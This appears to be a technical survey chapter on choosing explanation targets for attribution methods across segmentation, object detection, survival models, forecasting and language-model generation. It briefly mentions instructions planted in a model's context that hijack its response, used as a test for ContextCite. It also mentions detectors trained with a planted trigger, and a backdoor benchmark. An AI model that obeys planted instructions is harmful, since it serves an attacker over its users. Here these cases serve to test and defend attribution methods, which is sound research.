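The model seems to use the bicycle to tell riders from pedestrians. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, because a rider whose bicycle is out of view has less bicycle nearby to highlight. A single example gives more direct evidence. The model labelled a cow on a road as a horse, but labelled it correctly when Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings.

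### Masks drawn from a prompt

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object the user points to, and it has no classes. *Vision and Language Reference Prompt into SAM for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025) describes its output as a mask without a label, so there is no class logit to sum. There is still a logit at each pixel for whether it belongs to the object, and one could sum these over the predicted mask. (The papers on SAM cited here are about using or improving it, so this target and the two choices that follow are extrapolations.)

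A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt, such as a set of clicks. A user can hold the clicks fixed and attribute the mask to pixels, or hold the image fixed and remove clicks one at a time. The attribution map for one set of clicks may not apply to another, because these models are sensitive to prompt quality (*DGSeg*, 2026).

When SAM runs twice, a second choice is whether to repeat both passes on every altered image. *Domain-Guided Prompting of the Segment Anything Model for Seismic Interpretation* (2026) feeds the logits of a first mask back into the model as an extra prompt for the second. If those logits stay fixed while the image changes, the attribution covers only the second pass and may miss evidence that the first mask already contains. Repeating both passes explains the whole procedure. SAM3, the latest version that *DGSeg* describes, finds every object that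 matches a text query. Explaining one of those objects requires identifying it again in each altered image, which is the central difficulty with detectors.

### Detected objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) represent each box as four coordinates, an *objectness* score for whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. The network proposes many overlapping boxes. A filter then discards those with low confidence and those that largely repeat a more confident box.

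This leaves no fixed output to track from one altered image to the next. If a mask covers part of a dog, its box may shift, lose its label or vanish, and another box may take its place in the list. The third entry could be a dog in one run and a car in the next. Taking a derivative of the final list doesn't help either, because a small change in the image usually leaves the filter's choices unchanged, and a slightly larger one makes a box disappear abruptly.

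D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, searches each new list for the entry most similar to the original detection. For a target $d_t$ with box $L_t$ and class probabilities $P_t$, and a proposal $d_j$ with objectness $O_j$, the similarity is

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\cos(P_t, P_j)\cdot O_j.$$

IoU, or *intersection over union*, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The explanation target is the highest similarity among all proposals for the altered image:

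$$\gamma(u) = \max_j\, s\big(d_t, d_j(u)\big).$$

As an example, let the target be a dog in a box with corners (0, 0) and (10, 10), with probability 1 for "dog". Suppose the detector makes these proposals for a masked copy of the image:

| Proposal | Corners | IoU | Dog, cat, car | Cosine | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0), (12, 10) | 0.667 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.90 | 0.531 |
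| B | (0, 0), (10, 9) | 0.900 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.95 | 0.233 |
| C | (20, 0), (30, 10) | 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0 |

For proposal A, the boxes share an area of 80 and together cover 120, and the cosine is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2}$. The mask's score is 0.531. B has the better box but the wrong label, and C is a different dog. If another mask also removes A, the score falls to 0.233 and comes from a box labelled "cat". The product is low whenever any factor is low, so the score alone doesn't show whether the box moved or the label changed.

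D-RISE then proceeds like RISE, adding up 5,000 random masks weighted by their scores. One set of runs covers every object in the image, but took about 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on COCO photographs with YOLOv3. The highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object's box 96.6% of the time, against 73.0% for plain gradients and 52.3% for Grad-CAM. The area under the insertion curve was 0.562, compared with 0.456 for gradients. On the deletion test the difference was small (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better). They scored the insertion and deletion curves by the same similarity that D-RISE explains, which gives it an advantage over methods that explain only a class probability.

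A test with a planted flaw is more convincing. They trained a detector on images with a dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background. In the example they show, the map highlighted the dot.

The target needn't be something the model detected. Petsiuk and colleagues supplied the box and label for a backpack that the detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. So the network responded to the straps, and the failure may have come later, perhaps in the filter. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) extends another masking method to detectors and notes that applying LIME and RISE directly addresses only the class, not the location.

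### Gradients for one detection

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, avoid the matching problem by staying at the explicand. They pick one detection and take the gradient of one of its numbers, $Y$, which can be the class score or any of the four box coordinates. The map is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big),$$

where $A^k$ are feature maps, $\Phi$ smooths the derivatives slightly and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map would highlight every person in the picture when the user asks about one. Keeping the derivatives in place limits the map mostly to the person in question.

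Separate maps for each predicted number show which regions affect the class score and which affect the box coordinates, a distinction that D-RISE's product doesn't make. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class score depended on the centre of the object and the coordinates depended on its extremities. The meaning of a coordinate map depends on how the detector encodes a box. FCOS, one of the detectors they used, predicts distances from a central point, so a positive contribution makes the box larger. If a detector predicted the horizontal position of the left edge instead, a positive contribution would move that edge to the right and make the box smaller.

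They compared the methods on FCOS. Deletion and insertion are areas under curves in per cent, "hits" is how often the top pixel lay in the object's box, and "leakage" is the share of the score on objects that fell on the wrong ones:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Hits, COCO | Hits, CrowdHuman | Leakage, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.8 | 36.8 | 26.7% | 15.7% | 72.7% |
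| D-RISE | 73.4 | 43.4 | 82.6% | 1.5% | 66.3% |
| ODAM | 72.7 | 50.3 | 91.9% | 95.5% | 19.5% |

Zhao and Chan scored the curves by the detection's confidence, which ODAM explains, so each paper's test favours the quantity its own method explains. ODAM is clearly faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE takes about three minutes per image.

D-RISE's performance collapses on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes where only people are labelled, because of its similarity score. Zhao and Chan say that class probabilities carry little information when there are few classes. With a single class they carry none, because the score compares them by cosine, and the cosine between two positive numbers is always 1, whether the detector is 99% or 2% confident. In a crowd, another box nearly always overlaps the target, so hiding the person may hardly lower the score.

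ODAM needs an existing detection to differentiate, so it can't explain a missed backpack in this way. Its maps also describe small changes to one proposal and don't show what would make the filter discard it. Low leakage isn't always desirable. Zhao and Chan propose an additional training method that separates the maps of neighbouring objects, but the insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7 when they used it. They note that a detector with perfectly separate maps would not use context.

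### Survival curves

Survival models predict how long it will take until an event such as death. The output is a curve, $S(t\mid x)$, the probability that a patient with features $x$ is still alive at time $t$. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, compute the Shapley value of each feature at every time point, so that each feature $i$ receives a function of time, $\phi_i(t)$. Completeness holds at every moment:

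$$S(t\mid x) = \text{average prediction at } t + \sum_i \phi_i(t).$$

Each time point is a separate output, and the result of Biccari and colleagues on the Shapley axioms implies that treating them one by one is the only option. As with classes, one set of altered inputs is enough for all of them. (The review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns of a similarly named method, SurvSHAP, which does something else.)

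The functions matter most for a feature whose effect changes direction. Take a treatment that is protective at first and harmful later. Without it, the *hazard*, the rate of death among those still alive, is 0.2 per year. With it, the hazard is 0.1 for two years and 0.4 afterwards. Survival is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the hazard accumulated so far:

| Year | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Contribution of treatment |
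|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.905 | +0.086 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.819 | +0.148 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.368 | −0.081 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.247 | −0.121 |

The average contribution over the five years is 0.006, which makes the treatment look irrelevant. The average absolute contribution is 0.087, the same as for a treatment that raised survival by 0.087 throughout the five years. Krzyziński and colleagues rank features by the integral of $|\phi_i(t)|$, which prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling but doesn't show that the effect reverses. The ranking also depends on where the curve stops, since a longer study gives more weight to late effects.

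The choice between hazard and survival as the target matters here too. The treatment's effect on the hazard reverses at year 2, but its effect on survival reverses only at year 3, once the later deaths have cancelled the early gain. An attribution can also vary over time when the underlying effect is constant. A treatment that permanently halved the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 would contribute 0.086 to the survival probability at year 1, 0.25 at year 7 and 0.117 at year 20, because the survival curves with and without treatment both start at one and fall towards zero.

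Krzyziński and colleagues tested whether their method detects a feature whose effect reverses over time. They simulated 1,000 patients with one feature that is protective early and harmful later, and fitted a random survival forest and a Cox model. The Cox model assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times, so it can't represent a reversal. They measured the share of patients for whom a feature's attribution was positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5%. For the reversing feature, the share was 95.4% with the forest and 0% with the Cox model, so the explanation reflects the model and not just the data. But with the forest, the share was 48.1% even for a feature that was practically pure noise. The measure doesn't account for the size of the attributions, so a curve that fluctuates slightly around zero counts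 as much as a real reversal.

The SurvSHAP(t) paper also compares its feature rankings with those of SurvLIME, which approximates the model near the explicand with a Cox model and gives each feature one coefficient. The comparison used two simulated datasets where a Cox model provided the reference ranking. SurvSHAP(t)'s average rank correlation with the reference was 0.917 on the first dataset and 0.745 on the second, compared with 0.763 and 0.454 for SurvLIME. The reference ranking measures each feature from zero, while SHAP measures it from the average patient. This may be why agreement was lower on the second dataset, whose features don't average zero.

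#### Gradient methods for survival networks

*Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) applies gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients at each time point. Its main proposal, GradSHAP(t), approximates Shapley values by averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. In the paper's tests, GradSHAP(t) ranked features almost identically to SurvSHAP(t) and was much faster, especially with many features. Using more points on the integration path made it more accurate but slower.

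They, too, simulated a feature whose effect reverses, this time at $t = 2$. The reversal appeared in the gradients of CoxTime and DeepHit, two networks that allow effects to change over time, but not in those of DeepSurv, which assumes proportional hazards. (The paper describes the feature as harmful first and protective later, but its results show the opposite, so one of the two must have the sign wrong.) CoxTime also spread part of the changing effect over the other features, as the forest of Krzyziński and colleagues had done.

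Langbein and colleagues then trained a network on tissue images and four clinical features from patients with brain tumours. For a 43-year-old man, the network predicted above-average survival in the early months and below-average survival later. A mutation with a favourable prognosis raised his predicted survival throughout, but by less over time, while the tissue image lowered it. A single risk score would have averaged his early advantage and later disadvantage.

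### Forecasts with many steps

Time-series forecasters also return a curve, but their inputs are spread over time too, so a user may want to know which past hour affected which future hour. *NVExplain* (2026) attributes each step of the forecast to past inputs by following the model's internal representations. *PAX-TS* (2025) lets the user choose a property of the whole forecast to explain, such as its maximum. The hour at which the maximum occurs can change with the input. This kind of switching was a fault when the target was an image's predicted class, but someone planning for peak demand may want to explain the height of the peak whenever it occurs.

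*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats each measurement at each past time step as a player in a Shapley calculation and gives each forecast step its own payoff. On a weather dataset with 14 measurements, 24 past hours and 24 forecast hours, this produces 8,064 scores for one forecast. The paper summarises them by averaging their absolute values in two ways, one showing when in the past a measurement matters and the other showing how its importance changes along the forecast. Because the values are absolute, neither summary shows whether a measurement raised or lowered the forecast. *TIMING* (2025), which studies time-series classifiers, criticises many existing methods for likewise reporting only magnitude.

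*TempShap* uses the negative squared error as its payoff, so its scores explain how accurate the forecast was, not why the model made it. Suppose a measurement raises a forecast from 10 to 12. The measurement contributes +4 if the true value is 12, −4 if it is 10, and 0 if it is 11, even though the forecast moves by 2 in every case. Zhao and colleagues call the method retrospective for this reason, and also try a version that explains the forecast itself.

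When the forecaster is linear, one ordering of the measurements and its reverse are enough to compute exact Shapley values for squared error. Expanding the square leaves only terms that involve one or two measurements. In any pair, the measurement that comes first in one ordering comes second in the reverse, so averaging the two orderings splits the pair's joint effect equally, as the Shapley value requires. For the 336 inputs of the weather data, this takes 674 runs of the model instead of $2^{336}$. For nonlinear forecasters the scores are estimates, and Zhao and colleagues report that reversing the order helps more for some models and datasets than for others.

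Some hospital models make a new prediction every time a measurement arrives. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) points out that each prediction then has its own heat map over the whole record, with no obvious way to combine them. A record of 1,100 time steps has 1.21 million scores per feature and class. The paper also finds that the map for a prediction often depends on measurements taken later, which a doctor wouldn't have had at the time. Cutting the record off at the time of the prediction before altering any features would prevent this.

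## Explaining generated text

A language model's response is also a series of outputs, but each output becomes part of the input for the next one. The model writes a token, adds it to the text so far and computes a new distribution over its vocabulary. Attributing a response first requires turning this series of distributions into a number.

### The probability of a response

The usual choice is the log-probability of the text that the model actually wrote. By the chain rule of probability, it is a sum with one term per token:

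$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the *prefix*, the part of the response before token $t$. Scoring the response under an altered prompt takes one forward pass over that prompt and the original response, which returns all $L$ terms without generating any text.

A user can attribute each term separately, which gives a matrix of input tokens by output tokens. They can also attribute the whole sum, or only the terms for a chosen span such as a name or the final answer. For methods that are linear in the target, the scores for the whole sum or a span are sums of the corresponding columns of the matrix.

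The choice matters even for three tokens. Suppose a prompt contains the fact "The meeting has moved from Monday to Friday", the instruction "Reply in a full sentence" and a question about the day. The model replies "It's on Friday", which we treat as three tokens with these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | "It's" | "on" | "Friday" | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.529 |
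| Without the instruction | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.118 |
| Without the fact | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.132 |

Occlusion on the log-probabilities gives:

| Removed part | "It's" | "on" | "Friday" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1.79 | 0 | −0.29 | 1.50 |
| Fact | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The instruction has a higher summed score than the fact. Nearly all of that score comes from "It's", which is easy to predict from the complete prompt but doesn't identify the day. For "Friday", the token that gives the answer, the instruction's score is slightly negative. Long responses make this problem worse, because tokens that carry grammar and phrasing usually outnumber those that carry content. Attributing only "Friday" avoids the problem but requires someone to choose the span.

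### The token-by-token matrix in Inseq

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library built around the matrix. At each generation step, the library applies an attribution method to the explanation target, which it calls the *attributed function*. This function must return one number per example, according to Inseq's documentation page *Attribution Methods*. The built-in choices include the token's probability, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the difference in probability between two words. Users can limit the calculation to a span by giving start and end positions, or supply their own text for the library to score instead of the model's response.

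Another setting adds the generated prefix to the inputs that receive scores. It is off by default, although the prefix can hold the most useful part of the explanation. In one example, a translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where "leraar" means a male teacher and "zijn" means "his". For "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar" scored 0.13. For "leraar", "teacher" scored 0.20. When Sarti and colleagues replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability of the correct pronoun, "haar", rose by 0.20. The choice of noun had therefore made the wrong pronoun more likely, and scores for the English words alone would hardly have shown this.

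They also translated a Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun into English for 49 occupations, and the model chose "she" for only five. The difference in probability between "she" and "he" correlated with the percentage of women in each occupation (an absolute rank correlation of 0.44). For the difference in the occupation word's attribution, the correlations were near zero with two gradient methods and a non-significant 0.17 with integrated gradients, possibly because they reduced each word's scores to an unsigned length before comparing the two pronouns. As with saliency maps, subtracting such scores isn't the same as attributing the difference between the outputs.

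### What a fixed prefix hides

In the meeting example, the instruction scored zero at "on". Once the model has written "It's", it will write "on" with or without the instruction. But without the instruction it would probably have replied just "Friday", and there would have been no "on" to explain. The instruction affects "on" through "It's", and the score excludes this effect because the prefix is kept fixed.

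The score for the whole response still counts this influence, because it credits the instruction at "It's", where it made the difference. The omission is more serious when the target is a later span. Suppose a model works out a price of 12 in its reasoning and repeats it in its answer. A number in the prompt raises the probability of the first "12" from 0.10 to 0.95, and the model copies its intermediate result 99% of the time. With the reasoning fixed, the final "12" has a probability of 0.99 whether or not the prompt contains the number, so an attribution of the answer gives the number zero. If the model rewrote its reasoning each time, it would answer 12 with a probability of about 0.94 with the number and 0.11 without it. (This assumes that it answers 12 once in a hundred times after reaching a different intermediate result.)

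Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover such influence by following it back through the response. They first attribute every generated token to all the tokens before it, including generated ones. They then set negative scores to zero and rescale the scores for each generated token to sum to one. If row $t$ of the matrix $A$ holds the scores for token $t$, the influence along paths of every length is

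$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

We can picture this as a random walk that starts at the token of interest and steps back to earlier tokens with probabilities given by $A$. The score of a prompt token is the probability that the walk ends there. In the price example, the walk goes from the final "12" to the earlier "12" and then usually to the number in the prompt.

The graph was compared with plain summation for five attribution methods. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured what share of the original sentences received roughly equal credit. The graph did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence-by-sentence occlusion on the model Qwen 3 8B, the share rose from 0.230 to 0.425. The graph also improved all 80 deletion scores in the main results, where lower is better, although some fell only slightly, such as from 0.185 to 0.184.

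The rescaling discards information about how much the prompt mattered. The scores for "On" add up to the same total as those for "Friday", even though the probability of "On" never changed, and the instruction's score of −0.29 for "Friday" becomes zero. Walker and Ewetz argue for keeping only positive scores on the grounds that negative ones would keep changing sign when multiplied along paths, and would cancel. They report that the method got substantially worse without these constraints.

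### Attributing a statement to sentences

When a prompt contains whole documents, a score for each token is more detail than most readers want. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a chosen sentence of the response to sentences of the context. The target is the probability of that sentence with the earlier part of the response fixed.

Attribution methods try to find the text that led the model to write a statement. This differs from finding a citation, which should support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence, the context may contain no support for the resulting claim, but the attribution should still point to that sentence.

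Following LIME, the researchers delete random sets of context sentences, with every subset equally likely, and run the model on each of the $n$ shortened contexts. The vector $v_i$ marks the remaining sentences with ones and the deleted ones with zeros, and $f(v_i)$ is the resulting probability of the original statement. They then fit a linear function to the log-odds:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)} - b - w^\top v_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1.$$

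The weights $w$ are the attributions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because they are unbounded, like a linear function, whereas a probability lies between 0 and 1. For long statements, using the log-probability instead would make little difference. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.0115, whose log-odds (−4.45) and logarithm (−4.46) are almost equal.

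The LASSO penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$ sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because usually only a few sentences affect a given statement, and it allows the fit to work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Deleting about half the context at a time also gives different scores from deleting one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds are 2 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. In random subsets, the log-odds average 2 when the first sentence is present and 1 when it is absent, so without the penalty each sentence gets a weight of 1.

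Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method on two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the statement's log-probability. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With only 32 runs, their method matched or beat occlusion, gradients, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

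In another test, instructions planted in the context hijacked the response, and the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Attribution that doesn't search for supporting evidence has a practical use here, because a planted command may not support anything the model says.

### Regenerating the response

Some commercial models return only text, so a user can't compute the probability of a fixed response. The user can instead let the model write a new response after each change to the prompt and measure how similar it is to the original response. This also removes the fixed prefix, so the target includes influence that passes through earlier tokens.

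Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns a response into a number a *scalarizer*. Their framework, MExGen, can use the average log-probability per token of the original response, which ranks the inputs in the same way as the sum. For text-only models it offers several measures of similarity:

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
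|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts |
| BERT | How well the words of the two texts match, using embeddings of the words |
| BART, SUMM | The probability that another language model would produce the original text from the new one |
| Log NLI | The log-odds that the original text implies the new one, according to another model |

These targets measure changes in meaning more than changes in wording. Without the instruction in the meeting example, the model would probably reply "Friday". A good similarity measure would score this as nearly the same answer, although the log-probability of the original wording falls by 1.50. But every such measure relies on a second model with its own faults. If "It's on Monday" has an embedding close to that of "It's on Friday", Sim will give the fact a low score even though removing it changed the answer.

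MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits the important ones into phrases or words, which keeps the number of model runs manageable for long inputs. One of its attribution methods, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and sets the number of runs in proportion to the number of units. The table compares it with occlusion and with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text. The figures are the areas under a curve of the change in output as the highest-scoring 20% of tokens disappear, where higher is better:

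| Dataset and model | Target | C-LIME | Occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | Log-probability | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | Log-probability | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | Log-probability | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | Regenerated text (SUMM) | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | Regenerated text (SUMM) | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

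Occlusion falls further behind C-LIME when the target is regenerated text. The models differ too, but a plausible reason is that a model that always picks the most likely token may write the same response after a small change. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Friday" from 0.60 to 0.51, the reply stays the same and occlusion gives the sentence a score of zero. Removing several sentences together, as C-LIME does, is more likely to change the text.

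Monteiro Paes and colleagues also computed attributions with one scalarizer and tested them with another. They recommend using log-probability when it is available, because attributions based on it performed best across the tests. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, significantly more people thought the BERT attributions explained the summary faithfully. The participants could judge only how convincing an explanation looked, so the survey doesn't overturn the recommendation.

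#### Noise and cost

If the model samples its tokens at random, the similarity score varies even between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between samples. Estimating the effect of one sentence with a standard error of 0.01 then takes 200 responses with the sentence and 200 without it. A context of 50 sentences requires 10,200 responses. Occlusion with a fixed response requires 51 forward passes and has no sampling noise. Each pass is also faster than generating a response, since the model processes a fixed response all at once but has to write a new one token by token.

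The noise also affects the guarantees of the Shapley value, which assume that a given set of features always has the same score. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that whether these guarantees still hold for a randomly sampled response depends on the implementation. For example, an implementation can generate a single response for each set of features and reuse its score throughout the calculation. The attributions then still sum to the correct total, but a word with no effect can receive credit because the responses with and without it are different random samples.

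### Long responses and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering, so most of the tokens in a response may belong to the reasoning. Some recent methods still explain the log-probability of the entire response. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning, the answer and the token that ends the response, though it can also explain a shorter span. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the words being scored. It then divides the change in log-probability among those words, so the scores can be positive or negative and satisfy completeness.

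The method replaces the derivatives in the backward pass with average slopes between the two runs. When two changing quantities are multiplied, it credits each with its own change times the average of the other's two values. If one factor rises from 1 to 3 and the other from 2 to 4, their product rises by 10, of which the first factor gets $2\times3=6$ and the second $2\times2=4$. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

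On one deletion test with Qwen3-8B, the method scored best of seven in 10 of 13 tasks. On competition mathematics it scored 0.232, where lower is better, against 0.349 for FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows attributions back through the reasoning. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that required the model to look up several items at once. The deletion tests favour the method somewhat because they score the same fixed response that Liang and colleagues explain. On a more independent test, which checked whether the top-ranked words covered sentences planted in a long text, the method beat FlashTrace by 6 to 24 percentage points.

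Even when the reasoning text is held fixed, the model's internal state at each token still changes with the prompt, so an input can affect a late token through the state at an earlier one. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows these indirect routes in models that reason about pictures. In one example, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th among 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it second. The method also rescales the scores for the picture and the text, using the drop in the response's log-probability when either is fully masked. Without this rescaling, answer options and punctuation tended to outrank the picture.

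#### Explaining each step

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) make every reasoning step a target in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They delete one sentence or step at a time and record the average log-probability per token of every later step. One forward pass scores all the later steps, so a problem and response with 60 units in total need about 60 passes for the complete matrix. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their scores were 15 to 30% better than those of an earlier masking method at predicting the effect of removing steps. The earlier method measures changes in the whole next-token distribution instead of the probability of the words the model wrote.

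The masking method comes from *Thought Anchors* (2025), whose other technique regenerates the later text instead of keeping it fixed. It generates 100 continuations from a given sentence onwards and compares their final answers with those from continuations in which a different sentence replaces it, so the target is the distribution of answers. Sentences that organised the reasoning mattered more than those that carried out calculations. This may partly reflect the target, because a model can easily redo a missing calculation in a new continuation.

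Models often bring back a removed idea a few sentences later, so plain resampling can make an important idea look dispensable. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore also measures how much the answer changes when the idea is absent from all the remaining text. For the 60-unit problem, 100 continuations per unit would require 6,000 generated texts, and keeping an idea out can take repeated interventions on top of that.

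Some properties of a response, such as how long the model reasons, aren't the probability of any particular text. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that replacing the first token with one that usually begins longer reasoning lengthened the rest of the reasoning, even when the other tokens written so far stayed the same. The first token therefore affects later tokens directly, as well as through the tokens in between.

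In conversations with software agents, the source of a statement may lie many turns back. Direct attribution of the latest message tends to trace it only to the agent's own recent messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) treats each of those messages as a new target and traces it back further. On TauBench, a set of agent conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87% when the scores came from attention weights. With a scorer that used only text similarity and no model internals, the share rose from 39.8% to 76.5%.

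## Testing an attribution when the target is a choice

A deletion test removes features and plots how a score changes, so the tester also has to choose a target. The test then tends to favour attributions of that target. In the two-feature classifier, removing $a$ lowers $z_1$ by 3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1. But removing $a$ lowers $p_1$ by only about 0.20, while removing $b$ lowers it by about 0.38. An attribution of $z_1$ therefore ranks $a$ first and an attribution of $p_1$ ranks $b$ first. Both are correct for the same model, but each does better on the test when the tester plots its own target.

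### Why a test favours its own target

For occlusion, part of the advantage follows from the definition. A feature's occlusion score is the drop in the target when that feature is removed, so removing the top-ranked feature produces the largest possible first drop. An attribution of another target can at best match that drop. If the target is linear in the features, the drops add up, and the occlusion order gives the smallest possible area under the whole curve. Nonlinear targets have no such guarantee after the first step. For example, if two features duplicate each other, removing either one alone changes little, and occlusion ranks both too low.

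Tests that nudge the input instead of deleting features have a similar bias. Wang and Wang moved every pixel by a small amount in the direction of the explanation's sign. If the nudge has size $\varepsilon$ and follows the gradient of a target $h$, another target $\gamma$ changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_i \frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial x_i}\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\Big) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial x_i}\Big|.$$

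The right-hand side is the change when $h = \gamma$, so to first order nothing raises a target faster than its own gradient. In the running example, this test can't distinguish $z_1$ from $p_1$, because both gradients are positive for both features and the nudges are identical.

### Crossing the targets explained with the targets measured

The remedy is to attribute several targets and score each attribution on several targets. These are the areas under the deletion curves for the running example, where lower is better:

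| Target explained | Order of removal | Measured on z1 | Measured on p1 | Measured on z1 − z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | a, b | 1.5 | 0.633 | 1.5 |
| p1 | b, a | 2.5 | 0.544 | 0.5 |
| z1 − z2 | b, a | 2.5 | 0.544 | 0.5 |

The columns have different units, so numbers are comparable only within a column. The last two rows are equal because two features can be ordered in only two ways. Researchers who reported only the first column would conclude that explaining the logit works best, but the second column supports the opposite conclusion.

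A comparison of attribution *methods*, such as occlusion against integrated gradients, should give every method the same target. A comparison of *targets* should keep the method fixed and include at least one measure that none of the attributions explains. Several published comparisons come close to such a table:

| Study | Targets explained | Targets measured |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | Logit; mean, max and weighted contrast | Logit, probability, accuracy |
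| Yang and colleagues | Logit, probability | Changes in both |
| Lin and colleagues | Four similarity targets | Corpus similarity minus foil similarity; a linear classifier's probability |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Log-probability, measures of text similarity | The same kinds of measure |
| Liu and colleagues | A word's logit, two targets that need no chosen word | The correct word's log-probability |

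The closest experiment is one that Eriksson and colleagues repeated from Wang and Wang, with four gradient explanations on nine image classifiers. Nudging pixels along the plain logit gradient or mean contrast raised the logit, while nudging them along max or weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. This is roughly the pattern that the inequality predicts, but a deletion test might give a different one.

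The choice of target doesn't always matter. In the backdoor benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the methods performed consistently whether the score was a logit or a probability. Lin and colleagues call it "perhaps unsurprising" that their method wins when the test measures the method's own target. Liu and colleagues' target-blind scores won on a test that measured log-probability, but none of the rival methods explained log-probability, so this isn't a counterexample.

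#### The target can reorder the methods

Eriksson and colleagues also ran the blurring test on bird photographs with two methods besides Grad-CAM, and the explained output changed the ranking of the three. These are the shares of the second most likely species when they kept only its supporting pixels, where higher is better:

| Method | Explaining the logit | Explaining the probability |
|---|---|---|
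| Linear approximation | 0.560 | 0.738 |
| XGradCAM | 0.504 | 0.785 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.461 | 0.759 |

Linear approximation multiplies activations and derivatives cell by cell, and XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, gives more weight to derivatives where the activation is strong. Linear approximation ranked first of the three methods when they explained the logit and last when they explained the probability. The target mattered more than the method, since switching the target raised every score by at least 0.178, while the methods within a column differed by at most 0.099. For the most likely species, the order was the same with both targets. The test's bias towards explanations of the probability can't explain the change of order within a column.

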